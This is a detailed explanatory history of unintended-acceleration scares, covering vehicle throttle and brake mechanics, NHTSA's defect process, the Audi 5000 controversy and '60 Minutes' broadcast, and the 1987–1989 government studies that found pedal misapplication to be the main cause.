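# Unintended acceleration scares, from the Audi 5000 to Tesla, and what they suggest about AI failures

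## How unintended acceleration happens and how a defect is investigated

Unintended acceleration happens when a car speeds up without its driver intending it, whatever the cause. Drivers in the United States have reported it since the 1970s, and the reports twice grew into national scares, first over the Audi 5000 sedan from 1986 and then over Toyota's cars from 2009. Later disputes concern Teslas and cars in South Korea and Japan. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) handles such reports. It is the federal agency that sets vehicle safety rules, investigates defects and can order recalls. In nearly every case, people disagree about whether the car malfunctioned or the driver made a mistake. People now have the same argument about cars that partly drive themselves and about AI systems.

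In the most common kind of report, a driver pulling slowly into a parking space presses the brake, hears the engine race and hits a wall a few seconds later. The driver swears that the brake pedal was down the whole time, but mechanics find that the brakes work perfectly. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) reviewed a decade of complaints about cars of every make. In 69 percent of the 5,512 complaints where analysts could determine the starting speed, the trouble began at a standstill or below 15 mph, and those cases made up 84 percent of the crashes. Since 1989 NHTSA has used a narrower term for the typical event, "sudden acceleration incident", which means high-power acceleration from rest or very low speed with an apparent loss of braking.

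If the driver's account is right, the engine went to high power and the brakes failed at the same moment, and both then recovered without leaving a trace. Investigators find that hard to accept because of how cars are built.

### Pedal, throttle and brakes

A gasoline engine's power depends on how much air it takes in. The throttle, a hinged plate in the air intake, controls that air, and the fuel system meters out fuel to match. *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration* (Pollard and Sussman, 1989), a study by government researchers for NHTSA, explains how this narrows the search for a defect. Too much fuel without extra air floods the engine and stalls it. Air that leaks in past the fuel metering thins the mixture and usually reduces power. A small bypass passage, which keeps the engine turning at idle, can add some power if it sticks open, but in most cars considerably less than 20 horsepower.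 A full-power surge therefore needs an open throttle, so an investigator can concentrate on the few things that can open the plate or hold it open.

In older cars, the accelerator pedal pulled a cable that opened the throttle plate, and a spring closed it again. Besides the pedal, the only common device that could move the plate was the cruise control, which had its own actuator.

Electronic throttle control, which Toyota began to fit in the late 1990s, removes the cable. Sensors in the pedal report its position to the engine computer, which tells a small motor how far to open the plate. In the Toyota system, two sensors each send a voltage that varies with pedal position, and the computer checks one against the other. When it detects that one signal has failed, it stores a trouble code, lights a warning lamp and goes into "limp home" mode: the throttle can open no more than 15 degrees above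 idle, and it drops back to idle whenever the driver touches the brake. When both signals fail, the engine stays at idle. These safeguards are sensible, but the electronic design adds a possible cause of unintended acceleration. Something physical has to hold the plate open in a cable system, whereas in an electronic one a false signal could in principle do it, if the computer mistook the signal for a genuine press of the pedal.

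Neither design connects the brakes to the throttle. The brake pedal pushes fluid through its own lines to clamp pads against the wheels' discs, and a booster multiplies the driver's force. In most cars the booster runs on vacuum from the engine's air intake. In the Toyota Camrys that NHTSA tested for the 2011 assessment, the booster multiplied the driver's force five or six times.

Those tests show that a car's brakes normally overpower its engine by a wide margin. With the assist working, a driver needed between 15 and 44 pounds of force on the pedal to hold a Camry still at wide-open throttle, when the engine gives full power. Drivers use about 8 pounds on level ground with the engine idling. From 65 mph at full throttle, one steady press of 112 pounds or less brought every Camry to a stop or nearly so. The 1989 study had also found that stationary cars with their brakes firmly applied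 did not move when testers opened the throttle fully.

The exception covers some of the worst crashes. An engine at wide-open throttle makes almost no vacuum for the brake booster. The booster holds enough in reserve for one full application, but if the driver lets go and presses again, a few strokes use it up. With the reserve gone, the force needed to hold a stationary Camry rose to between 87 and 268 pounds, and the upper figure is more than a driver can reasonably produce. People pump the pedal when a car doesn't slow as they expect. Speed makes matters worse, because the energy the brakes must absorb grows with the square of the speed while the engine keeps adding more. After miles of braking against full power, the pads overheat and lose their grip, which is called brake fade. NHTSA had seen such heat damage only in cars whose accelerators had jammed open at highway speed.

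The agency uses this to judge complaints that the brakes did not work. It believes them if the car was already moving at medium or high speed and the driver pumped the pedal or braked repeatedly, but not if the incident began in a parking space, where the first press should have held the car and the brakes had no time to overheat.

In *How Brakes Can Fail During a Sudden Acceleration Incident*, Belt (2024) disputes the inference that brakes worked during an incident because they test sound afterwards. He is right that a later test is only indirect evidence. The weight of his objection depends on whether brakes can fail for a few seconds and then work again. Pollard and Sussman looked for a way this could happen and found none that was plausible and fitted the reports. They could only assess the mechanisms they thought of, so it helps to have evidence from the seconds before the crash, which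 the next part of the inquiry supplies.

### The possible causes and their traces

| Cause | What happens | Usual setting | Trace to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedal misapplication | The driver presses the accelerator instead of, or along with, the brake, usually without knowing it | Parking and other slow maneuvers; over in seconds | No damaged part; a crash recorder shows the accelerator down and the brake off or late |
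| Pedal entrapment | An object, typically a floor mat, holds the accelerator down after a hard press | Highway; can last minutes | A loose or wrong mat, burnt brake pads |
| Sticking pedal or throttle | Friction, a frayed cable, a broken spring or ice stops the pedal or plate from returning | As the driver eases off, often at partial power | A worn or binding part that a mechanic can see or feel |
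| Cruise-control fault | The actuator pulls the throttle open | Road speed, with the system switched on | Usually a lasting fault in the unit, plus a failed brake cut-off |
| Electronic or software fault | The computer receives a false pedal signal or gives a false command | In principle, any | A stored trouble code if the computer detects the fault; possibly nothing if it does not |

The mechanical causes are well documented. Investigations before the Audi affair had already led to recalls for trapped pedals, iced throttles, ill-fitting throttle parts and binding cables, according to the National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*, which outside experts wrote at the agency's request. Investigators had physical evidence in each case. Such faults tend to persist after a crash, so the engine may race again when restarted.

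Cruise control is a less likely cause than it seems. Most units in the 1989 study would not engage below a minimum speed, typically 25 to 35 mph, which rules them out for a car in a driveway. Pressing the brake also disconnects them, and most factory-fitted systems do this in two separate ways, one electrical and one that releases the vacuum. For cruise control to hold the throttle open while the driver brakes, several parts would have to fail together and then all work again the next day.

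Electronic faults are hard to investigate. Pollard and Sussman accepted that an intermittent fault might leave almost no physical evidence, so they asked instead that investigators be able to reproduce it, in the car or on a laboratory bench. That is a reasonable demand, though investigators would need patience or luck to reproduce a fault that depends on a rare coincidence. Pollard and Sussman also conceded that only a special test facility could reliably diagnose a program disrupted by a burst of interference.

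NHTSA later added a statistical argument. For a Toyota throttle to open wide without setting a trouble code, two electrical faults would have to occur in the right order and within precise ranges of resistance. Faults that just miss those ranges do set codes, and they should be far more common. If the undetected failures were happening on the road, repair records should therefore contain many codes from these near misses. The argument works well for faults of this kind, where engineers know which conditions escape detection, but less well for faults nobody has thought of.

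Causes can also combine. A sticking idle valve may make a car surge briefly, at far less than full power, and the startled driver may then press the accelerator instead of the brake. A finding of "driver error" correctly explains the crash but omits the fault that startled the driver.

Pedal misapplication breaks nothing in the car. For decades, investigators identified it by elimination. If they found no fault in the brakes or throttle, they concluded that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. The driver's testimony fits this conclusion better than one might expect, because a person who insists on having pushed the pedal as hard as possible very likely did push a pedal that hard, even if it was the accelerator. Still, an explanation reached by elimination will not persuade someone who remembers braking.

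### What an event data recorder adds

A car's event data recorder stores a few readings from the seconds before a crash. On the Toyotas that NHTSA inspected in 2010, these included vehicle speed, accelerator pedal position and whether the brake light switch was on. The agency obtained its first device for reading Toyota's recorders in March of that year. Until then, its field inspectors had relied on the wreck, the scene, the service history and what people told them.

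The readings differ fairly clearly between two of the causes. In one crash that inspectors traced to a floor mat, the accelerator signal stayed high and flat while the brake switch was on throughout, which is the pattern produced when a driver brakes against a trapped pedal. In the 39 crashes that the agency attributed to pedal misapplication, the accelerator signal usually held steady or rose toward the impact, and in 29 of them the recorder showed no braking.

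Recorders save data only if the impact is hard enough, and five of the 58 cars inspected in 2010 had nothing stored. The brake reading shows whether the driver pressed the brake, but not how hard. The accelerator reading is a voltage from the pedal's sensors, so a false signal could look the same as a driver pressing the pedal. The brake reading is therefore better evidence. If a driver braked hard during an electronic fault, the record should show both pedals pressed, but most of these records had the brake off. Some critics disputed the data from the prototype devices used to read Toyota's recorders, and NHTSA responded by comparing the devices' output with independent instruments on a test track and with the physical evidence from each crash. NASA engineers who assisted the agency noted that cars had no way to preserve the state of their software after an unintended acceleration event.

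### From complaint to recall

Under US law, a manufacturer that learns of a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days, write to owners within 60 days of that report and repair the cars free of charge. Most recalls happen this way, with no formal investigation. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), the agency's Office of Defects Investigation, which has just over 90 staff, steps in when it sees a problem that the manufacturer has not reported.

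Investigations start with complaints, which anyone can file online or by telephone. The agency received 75,267 in 2019. Manufacturers must also submit data, including claims of death or injury, warranty repairs and dealer reports. Screeners discard anything unrelated to safety, group similar cases and rate each group on a grid of severity against frequency. In the agency's sample grid, a fault that can kill and gives the driver little or no warning is rated yellow at the lowest frequency and red at every higher one.

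*NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall* states that no set number of reports triggers an investigation. NHTSA opened one Toyota inquiry in 2007 based on five complaints and another in 2008 based on one complaint and one field report.

The complaint form has no box for unintended acceleration, so analysts have to identify these cases from the owner's narrative. Since 1989 they have also sorted the narratives by the pattern of events described. If the car accelerated from a low speed and the brakes seemed to fail at the same moment, they treat this as a sign of pedal misapplication. According to the National Academies committee, the agency sorts complaints this way to save investigators' time for cases where a defect is more likely. However, a real defect that produced the same pattern would be less likely to be investigated.

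Owners who think NHTSA has missed a defect can file a defect petition, which formally asks it to open an investigation. In 2003 the owner of a 1999 Lexus filed one after three surges, one of which had ended in a low-speed crash and a traffic ticket. NHTSA compared the model's complaint rate with those of two rival cars, found nothing unusual and denied the petition. It publishes its reasons for denying a petition in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

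A formal NHTSA investigation has two stages. In the preliminary evaluation, which generally took up to 120 days at the time of the 2011 assessment, investigators demand records from the manufacturer and analyze them alongside the complaints. If they still suspect a defect, they move on to an engineering analysis, which includes vehicle tests at the agency's laboratory in Ohio and often requests for data from competing manufacturers. If the evidence supports a defect and the company still doesn't act, NHTSA can send a letter requesting a recall, then make a formal finding of a defect and order one. To enforce that order in court, it must prove that a substantial number of failures have happened or are likely, and that they pose an unreasonable risk.

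Cases seldom get that far. In 2019 the agency oversaw 966 recalls covering 38.6 million vehicles but needed only 88 formal investigations, because companies usually agreed to a recall during the discussions. But a 2023 audit by DOT OIG, the Transportation Department's internal watchdog, found that the defects office had missed its own deadlines for all five types of investigation examined and did not consistently document the information it relied on.

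### Two agencies, two questions

A second federal body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates why some of these crashes happened and recommends changes, but it cannot order a recall. NHTSA's leading example of pedal misapplication is a crash the NTSB investigated in Santa Monica, California, in July 2003, in which a car kept going for 750 feet, killing 10 people and injuring 63. In 2009 the NTSB reported on a series of accidents involving school buses and other heavy vehicles. According to the National Academies committee's summary, the drivers all reported that their brakes had failed, but investigators found no damage to the brakes, and the board concluded that the drivers had pressed the accelerator.

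NHTSA investigates whether a group of vehicles shares a defect that endangers the public, and it can answer no without learning what happened in a particular car. It does not see its mission as including tests of every conceivable way a car's electronics might fail. In 2008 the owner of a Toyota Tacoma pickup petitioned the agency after two surges within two hours. Investigators interviewed the owner and more than 60 other drivers with similar stories, tested vehicles and questioned Toyota. They found no evidence of a defect and could not identify a likely cause for the reports, and the agency denied the petition.

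## Audi 5000, 1978–1987: complaints, recalls and a television report

Audi, a German carmaker owned by Volkswagen, began selling the 5000 in the United States in 1978. It competed with Volvo, BMW and Cadillac, and by 1987 it cost about $23,000. Within a few years, owners of automatic 5000s were reporting that their cars surged when they shifted from Park to Drive or Reverse, and they said they were pressing the brake at the time.

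Wathen (1987), in *Audi*, tells the early history from the owners' side. He directed the New York Public Interest Research Group (NYPIRG), a consumer organization that campaigned for a recall, so his dates and figures are more useful than his judgments. He reports that 107 people had complained to Audi of unintended acceleration accidents by early 1982, and that in April the company gave NHTSA data indicating a rate of one accident for every 900 cars.

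### Floor mats and pedals

Audi blamed floor mats and recalled 92,000 cars in April 1982. According to NHTSA's record of the recall, a badly placed mat could catch on a part under the accelerator and keep the pedal from returning fully to idle. Dealers fitted a guide to hold the pedal clear. The hazard was real, but it explained few of the complaints, because the drivers said they had only just put the car in gear and had not touched the accelerator. Pollard and Sussman later acknowledged that a trapped pedal could fit these accounts if it had stuck before the driver started the engine. Wathen faults NHTSA for accepting the explanation without proof from Audi and without obtaining the 107 accident reports it had formally requested.

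The accidents continued, and in September 1983 Audi recalled 117,000 cars so that dealers could add a plate that raised the brake pedal. A shoe covering both the brake and the accelerator would then press the brake first. Audi now argued that drivers unfamiliar with the car were stepping on both pedals at once, but NHTSA's record of the recall lists a fault in the car, too small a difference in height between the pedals.

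### The owners organize

In January 1984 Alice Weinstein, a New York woman, shifted her Audi into reverse to leave her driveway and ended up in a snowbank. Her dealer told her she must have stepped on the gas, and she kept driving the car. Almost a year later it crossed a lawn and hit a tree, throwing her and her teenage daughter into the windshield. Marion Weisfelner, a Long Island business owner, had also hit a tree in her Audi. The two women collected the names of other owners and formed the Audi Victims Network.

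The owners found allies in NYPIRG and the Center for Auto Safety, a Washington group. Consumers Union and Ralph Nader founded the Center in 1970, according to *Statement of Clarence M. Ditlow* (Ditlow, 2010), which was given to the Senate. Ditlow directed the Center and spoke for the owners throughout. He also co-wrote *Sudden Acceleration* (Castelli, Nash and colleagues, 2003), which called driver error a myth. *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause* (Belt, 2025), on the Center's website, still disputes the government's finding.

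On March 19, 1986, the network, both consumer groups and New York's attorney general, Robert Abrams, petitioned NHTSA to investigate the car and recall it. In May, three executives of Volkswagen of America, the importer, faced more than a hundred owners at a community center in Plainview, New York. The executives said engineers had examined 93 cars after accidents and found nothing wrong. They said most of the drivers were new to the Audi 5000 and shorter than five feet five inches, and had probably pressed the wrong pedal. They also said Audi would send out audio cassettes on how to sit and where the controls were, and would adjust the pedals in a third recall, which it never carried out.

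NYPIRG answered with its own survey of more than 200 drivers, who were on average an inch taller than the national norm and usually knew the car well. Neither side had a random sample, and if the drivers supplied their own heights, the extra inch means little. NYPIRG also reported that 85 percent of the drivers had a foot on the brake when the surge began, but this doesn't settle the cause, because drivers who press the accelerator by mistake also remember braking.

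Audi's explanation was a disastrous way to talk to customers. Its buyers had a median age of 42 and an average household income of $69,000, and a General Motors official told the Washington Post that even if Audi was right, it was foolish to tell such people they couldn't drive. The Los Angeles Times ran the Post's report in December 1986 under the headline *'Defect' Flap Driving Audi Buyers Away*.

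Audi changed course in July 1986 and announced an automatic shift lock, which holds the gear lever in Park until the driver presses the brake. It promoted the device with television advertisements in New York. In them, the head of "Citizens for Safer Highways" thanked the company for dealing with an industry-wide problem. Betty Furness, a consumer reporter at WNBC, then found that the organization consisted of that one man and that Audi was paying him. Audi pulled the advertisements.

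NHTSA opened a formal defect investigation of the Audi 5000 on August 15. The same day, according to Wathen, it dropped an investigation covering 60 million General Motors cars and more than 3,000 accidents. The two decisions look more consistent when accident rates are compared. The General Motors cars had about five accidents per 100,000 cars. By December NHTSA had reports of 417 accidents among roughly 230,000 Audis, or about 180 per 100,000.

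### "Out of Control"

On November 23, 1986, CBS broadcast a 17-minute segment titled "Out of Control" on its weekly news magazine, "60 Minutes". *Lurching Into Reverse* (Farrell, 1998), a critical investigation for the media magazine Brill's Content, gives the most detailed account of how CBS made it. The correspondent, Ed Bradley, interviewed six people who blamed the Audi for their accidents, two of which were fatal. The best remembered was Kristi Bradosky, whose six-year-old son Joshua had opened the garage door for her at their home near Canton, Ohio, that February. The car surged forward and crushed him against the back wall. She insisted to Bradley that her foot had been on the brake.

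Two of the importer's executives, Philip Hutchinson and Robert Cameron, spoke for the company and repeated that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal. Hutchinson later complained that Bradley had asked the same question four or five times to provoke them. The segment's producer, Allan Maraynes, replied that going over an answer again was a normal part of interviewing.

Viewers also saw an Audi take off from rest while its accelerator pedal sank with no foot on it. William Rosenbluth, a consultant for people suing Audi, had prepared the car. He told Farrell that he had drilled a hole in the transmission and piped fluid into it. Many retellings describe compressed air instead, including *Manufacturing the Audi Scare* (Huber, 1989), a newspaper column by a campaigner against product-liability suits. Olson (1993), who shared Huber's view of such suits, leaves open in *It Didn't Start With Dateline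 NBC* whether it was air or fluid. He adds that the tank apparently sat on the front passenger seat, out of the camera's view. On air, Bradley relayed Rosenbluth's theory that unusually high transmission pressure could build up and told viewers to "watch the pedal go down by itself", but he did not tell them that Rosenbluth had supplied the pressure in this car.

The effect depended on a rigid linkage in Audi 5000s built before the 1984 model year. It joined the throttle to the automatic gearbox's kickdown valve, which makes the car drop to a lower gear when the driver floors the accelerator. Enough pressure on the valve could therefore pull the throttle open. According to Pollard and Sussman's report, this took at least 117 pounds per square inch. The pressure on the valve never exceeds 85 in normal use, and is about 5 when the engine is idling, as it is when a driver shifts out of Park.

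The government engineers could also open the throttle this way, by inducing several part failures and pressurizing passages in the transmission. What Rosenbluth had shown was therefore physically possible. But on the road, several parts would have had to fail together, and the damage would have been easy to find. Investigators found none in the cars they examined. Audi also changed the linkage for 1984 so that the valve could no longer move the throttle, but the rate of complaints did not fall. Bradosky was driving a 1985 model, so the fault demonstrated on television could not have killed her son.

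Rosenbluth defended his work as a test. He said he had wanted to show that one could get an acceleration, and that "60 Minutes" had asked to film it and knew what he was doing. That is a fair defense of an experiment prepared for a lawsuit, but it leaves CBS responsible for explaining the experiment. Maraynes thought it was obvious to viewers that they were watching a test, and doubted that a caption would have helped. He said the program had presented a theory without endorsing it. Neither argument addresses the problem that viewers could hardly judge the theory without knowing that it took a drill and an outside supply of pressure to make the car accelerate.

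CBS repeated the segment in September 1987. On March 12, 1989, after government researchers had found no fault that could explain the typical accident, Bradley reported that their study supported Audi's position, but he called the findings an opinion and did not mention the prepared car. He later insisted on Larry King's talk show that the story was true, and noted that the owners interviewed included a policeman and a state auto inspector. Don Hewitt, the program's executive producer, argued that Audi would not have changed the car if nothing had been wrong.

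The shift lock is weak evidence for Hewitt's argument, because Audi had announced it four months before the broadcast and its purpose is to stop drivers from shifting without braking. The engine parts are better evidence. According to the catalogue of IRE, an association of investigative journalists, the segment reported that Audi blamed drivers but "discreetly recalled engine parts". Audi had begun replacing some of the valves that control idle speed in July 1986, alongside an unrelated recall.

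### The recalls of 1987

On December 23, 1986, a month after the broadcast, NHTSA asked Audi to recall the car. Audi officials said they were puzzled, because dealers were already installing shift locks. NHTSA officials told the Post they wanted to push the company to study the problem more fully. Audi agreed to the recall on January 15, 1987. In its press release, *Audi Agree to Recall 5000 Model* (1987), the company promised only that the lock would substantially reduce incidents.

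NHTSA's record of the shift-lock recall covers 251,102 cars, essentially every 1978–86 Audi 5000 with an automatic gearbox. It lists the defect as sudden acceleration that may occur when the driver shifts out of Park, but names no faulty part. The agency had obtained the recall based on the complaint rate, before anyone had established what was causing the complaints. Dan Howell of the Center for Auto Safety dismissed the recall as a "relabeling" of what Audi was already doing, according to the Associated Press report carried as the Los Angeles Times' *250,000 Audis Recalled to Fix Surges in Speed*.

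A second recall that month did concern a faulty part, the idle stabilizer, a valve that regulates engine speed at rest. In some 81,000 cars it could wear and make the engine surge. NHTSA's record of the idle-valve recall includes a warning of collisions in confined spaces if the driver did not brake in time. In October Audi recalled 57,000 cars to replace the valve's electronic control unit, which, according to NHTSA's record of the October recall, could malfunction and sometimes raise the idle speed. Audi's own tests, reported in October 1986, had shown that a fully open valve could bring the car to 20 or 25 mph in about ten seconds. Such a surge could put a car into a garage wall even if it did not startle the driver into a pedal mistake. Huber's claim that there was nothing wrong with the car is therefore too strong. So is the claim in a recent retelling, Jalopnik's *You Can Blame 60 Minutes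 For 'Unintended Acceleration'*, that Audi "couldn't issue a recall" because the problem didn't exist.

The shift lock also offered a way to test the drivers' accounts. If their feet had been on the brake all along, a device that made them brake before shifting would change nothing, and Howell predicted that it would fail for that reason. Weinstein said that it fixed the driver and not the car. But the service manager at a Maryland dealership told the Post that customers came back after about one installation in five, complaining that the lever was stuck. Some were surprised to hear that they had to press the brake first, which suggests that they had always shifted without it.

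By late December 1986 dealers had fitted about 65,000 locks. Audi knew of 11 accidents in cars with locks but denied that any was a sudden acceleration with a properly installed lock. The Center counted nearly 40 by the following spring. These accidents were too few and too poorly documented to settle much. Pollard and Sussman later found lower complaint rates in cars retrofitted with the lock than in comparable cars without it, which is hard to explain if the drivers had been braking.

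### What the casualty figures counted

Several totals circulated in these months, including one in Time magazine, which was careful to call the accidents alleged.

| Who gave the figure | Reported by | Accidents | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, December 1986 | Los Angeles Times | 417 | 228 | 4 |
| NHTSA, January 1987 | Los Angeles Times | not given | 271 | 5 |
| NYPIRG's director, May 1987 | Wathen | 1,500 | over 400 | 7 |
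| CBS, September 1987 | Farrell | 1,200 | 400 | 5 |
| Time, undated | Time | over 1,300 | 441 | 5 |

These figures all count accidents that drivers attributed to sudden acceleration, and nobody had confirmed the cause of each one. The first row comes from 561 complaints in NHTSA's files, some of which involved no crash. Wathen does not say who compiled his totals. He mentions reports from Canada, Australia and Europe, and one of the fatal accidents he describes involved a Swedish driver, so the seven deaths he counts may include some outside the United States.

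Reported accidents rose by about a thousand between December and May as older accidents came to light, partly because news coverage prompted owners to report them. Some of the increase may also have come from Audi's files, because NHTSA did not ask the company for a full list of accident reports until three months into its formal investigation.

Even so, by October 1988 NHTSA had reports of 556 accidents for every 100,000 Audi 5000s sold, against 28 for the next-worst model. Audi's spokesman answered such comparisons by correctly pointing out that about 99 percent of owners had had no trouble. But a rare defect can still kill people, and the gap between the Audi and its rivals needed an explanation whichever side was right.

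### The Akron trial

The Bradoskys sued Audi and Volkswagen of America for $48 million, and the case came to trial in Akron, Ohio, in June 1988. The main evidence against them came from the day of the accident, when Steven Zerby, the police officer at the scene, wrote in his report that Kristi Bradosky's foot "slipped off the brake pedal onto the gas pedal". He and other witnesses testified that she had said so. According to her own lawyer, she conceded under cross-examination that she might have told Zerby her foot was on the accelerator. The jury found no defect in the car.

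"60 Minutes" had not mentioned the police report. Maraynes knew about it before the broadcast and had discussed it with the family. He told Farrell that Bradosky denied making the statement and that the program's staff had dealt with the question at the time. Hewitt said Farrell's question was the first he had heard of it.

Bradosky's statement may be unreliable. She was hysterical when she gave it, at the hospital where her dying son had just been taken, and a mother in that state might blame herself for something the car had done. But it was also her earliest recorded account, and she gave it before the family had spoken to lawyers or television producers. CBS did not tell viewers about the statement, so they could not weigh it for themselves.

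A jury could find Audi liable even when the driver had made a mistake. Weeks after the Akron verdict, a California jury awarded about $3.5 million to a woman who had pressed both pedals at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audi Ordered to Pay Woman Injured in Crash* (1988).

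## The government studies of 1987–1989 and the wrong-pedal explanation

When Audi agreed in January 1987 to fit shift locks, NHTSA still could not explain most of the accidents. In about 15 years it had opened more than 100 investigations of similar complaints, involving more than 20 manufacturers, and had treated each one separately. In October 1987 its administrator, Diane Steed, ordered an independent review of the whole subject.

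The Transportation Systems Center, a government laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, conducted the study, and Pollard and Sussman wrote the report, dated January 1989. The center was not entirely independent of NHTSA, since it belonged to the same department and had been helping the agency with the Audi investigation since early 1987. But it brought in eight outside specialists, including John Heywood, who directed MIT's automotive laboratory, Philip Sampson, a psychologist at Tufts University, and Raymond Magliozzi, a Cambridge garage owner who had created the radio show "Car Talk" with his brother. Carmakers had to hand over their own studies of the problem, along with wiring diagrams and the program code for their engine computers.

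The engineers concentrated on ten cars: two model years of the Audi 5000 and one model each from Buick, Cadillac, Chevrolet, Chrysler, Mercedes, Mercury, Nissan and Toyota. They chose some for their high complaint rates and others because many models shared their designs. Staff also telephoned about 20 owners and inspected a few cars.

Pollard and Sussman thought that news coverage had stretched the phrase "sudden acceleration" to cover sticking throttles and fast idling. NHTSA adopted their narrower definition, which excluded these problems. This affected the result, because the definition requires both high power and an apparent loss of braking. A driver who presses the wrong pedal produces both at once, whereas a car would need two faults.

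### Cruise controls, interference and brakes

Because sticking parts are easy to find afterwards, the cruise control was the natural suspect in crashes that left no evidence.

Testers at NHTSA's test center in Ohio short-circuited the cruise controls so that they opened the throttle as fast as they could. Nearly every car accelerated more slowly this way than with the pedal floored. A 1984 Audi needed 6.5 seconds to reach 30 mph instead of 5.3, and a Mercedes needed 9 seconds instead of 3.8. In another series, testers let the fault run for two seconds and then pressed the brake with 60 pounds of force. The Audis stopped within 19 feet of where they had started, while the Chevrolet Camaro, the most powerful car for its weight, traveled up to 79 feet.

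Engineers in Cambridge ran the Audi's cruise-control units for several months in a chamber where they varied the temperature from 0 to 150°F and the supply voltage from 10 to 16 volts. Electrical noise sometimes switched on the pump that opens the throttle, but never for more than half a second, too short to matter. A citizens' band (CB) radio transmitter inside the chamber affected every unit, almost always by closing the throttle. At the test center, technicians fired several hundred sparks of up to 25,000 volts around the engine and dashboard wiring of each car. One cruise control failed, but no throttle opened.

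The team also drew evidence from the pattern of complaints. Millions of cars carried CB radios or cellular phones, but owners did not report surges that began as the driver keyed the microphone. Electrical faults become more common as a car ages, but most of the complaints came from cars with few miles on them. Cars with and without cruise control had about the same complaint rate.

This evidence is strong against cruise control and interference as common causes, but it can't rule them out as rare ones. The cruise control in some early-1980s Audis could open the throttle after a single fault, and Pollard and Sussman said it might have contributed to a few incidents. One manufacturer had already recalled cars in which substandard transistors let electrical noise hold the throttle open. Nobody is known to have crashed, because the brake pedal still disconnected the system. Tests on a handful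 of good units would not have revealed a bad batch like that one.

In 1999 an Arkansas lawyer, Sandy McMath, asked NHTSA to reopen the study. He represented the parents of two boys, one of whom had died after an alleged sudden acceleration, and he argued that the agency had neglected faults that bypass the cruise control's logic. Investigators inspected and drove the car, interviewed its mechanics and took apart the valve that releases the cruise control when the driver brakes. They found no support for his theory, and the agency denied the petition in a Federal Register notice (2000). McMath's criticism was partly wrong, because the short circuits in the Ohio tests had bypassed the logic, and the brakes had stopped the cars. But the tests could not show how often such short circuits happen on the road.

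The brake tests gave more support to drivers of some cars who said their brakes had failed. Testers floored the accelerator for two seconds, then kept it floored while pressing the brake with 60 pounds of force. The Camaro needed 82 feet to stop, compared with 22 when they released the throttle. In reverse from 30 mph, it needed 292 feet instead of 54. Stopping the powerful rear-wheel-drive cars as quickly as possible in reverse took at least 175 pounds of force, more than about half of women and a few men can apply. Drivers without that strength could honestly say that sound brakes had failed. But something still had to hold the throttle open, and where the investigators found no sticking part and no cruise-control fault, Pollard and Sussman called pedal misapplication "the inescapable conclusion".

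### A surge strong enough to startle

The team did confirm one electronic fault that made a car accelerate by itself. The Audi 5000's idle valve was larger than most, and when it opened fully it could add 20 horsepower. The car then accelerated at nearly 0.3 g, or about 6.5 mph per second, but the acceleration fell to a few hundredths of a g in less than two seconds. Pollard and Sussman judged this far too weak to be the event drivers described.

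Judging by their figures, a driver could mistake the idle fault for full throttle. With the pedal floored, the two Audis took about five seconds to reach 30 mph, an average of 0.26 to 0.29 g. The idle fault pushes the car about that hard for an instant. The driver would need a second or two to notice the difference, and by then might already have stamped on a pedal.

Three experiments tested whether a startled driver presses the wrong pedal. NHTSA's test center put 32 ordinary drivers in a 1986 Audi whose idle speed an experimenter could raise without warning. One pressed the accelerator by mistake, which gave a jolt of 0.6 g, and lost control so badly that the experimenter had to cut the engine. John Tomerlin of the magazine Road & Track tested 130 people in three cars in the same way, and two pressed the wrong pedal while reversing. He then tested 169 people in a car whose throttle he could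 open fully, and one pressed the accelerator.

In total, there were four errors among 331 people, or roughly one in 80. NHTSA later put the Audi's reported rate at 586 per 100,000 cars. If one surprised driver in 80 hits the wrong pedal and every mistake is reported, that rate would require about one startling surge for every two cars. A fault that recurs in the same car could produce that many, but nobody measured how often the valve caused surges. People who know they are in an experiment are probably better prepared than someone backing out of a driveway. The experiments show that drivers make this mistake, but not that idle surges caused most of the Audi accidents.

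A car can also startle its driver without any idle fault. Investigators had documented cars that started in gear because a safety switch had failed. Other drivers had started the engine in Neutral, thinking the lever was in Park, and then found the car moving in the wrong direction when they shifted.

### Evidence for the wrong pedal

Besides ruling out defects, Pollard and Sussman noticed that almost none of the complaints involved manual cars, although manuals and automatics have much the same engines and throttles. To set off in a manual, a driver has to place both feet correctly, which makes a mistake less likely. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the driver of a manual starts with a foot on the clutch, and an engine that races with the clutch down doesn't move the car. The same fault could therefore occur in both kinds of car and cause crashes only in automatics.

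Complaint rates also fell steeply with mileage in all the models the team checked, including the Audi, the Honda Accord and every Mercedes. Pollard and Sussman took this as a sign that drivers make fewer mistakes as they get used to a car. Wolfgang Reinhart, an NHTSA investigator, reported similar patterns in a 1994 paper for NHTSA's Fourteenth International Technical Conference on Enhanced Safety of Vehicles. Drivers of borrowed or newly acquired cars had more than their share of accidents, and in certain American cars drivers over 70 had about five times the average rate per mile. A manufacturing fault that shows up early could also explain the mileage figures, as could owners complaining more readily about new cars, but a faulty part would not explain why accidents were more common among older drivers and people driving borrowed cars.

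The pedals could explain why some models did so much worse than others. When testers tilted a foot so that it pressed both pedals lightly, all the cars with high complaint rates moved, and the sensation was much like pressing the brake alone. The team measured this effect with what it called the "critical vertical offset". They clamped a device to the brake pedal, with an adjustable screw that also pushed the accelerator, as an overlapping shoe would. A tester put the car in gear, pressed the device with 40 pounds of force and noted whether the car stayed still, then lengthened the screw by a quarter of an inch and tried again. The critical offset is the greatest length at which the brakes still held the car. If it is low, a foot on the brake that slightly overlaps the accelerator can set the car moving.

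Among 17 cars, those with high complaint rates mostly had an offset of about an inch or less and pedals no more than about two and a half inches apart. The Honda Civic had similar pedals but few complaints, and the Mercury Marquis had more than its share of complaints despite a larger offset. The pattern suggests that pedal layout may have contributed, but the team devised the measurement after test drives had led it to suspect the pedals, and nobody had yet published an independent check. Reinhart summarized three earlier NHTSA studies in which pedal dimensions had failed to predict complaint rates.

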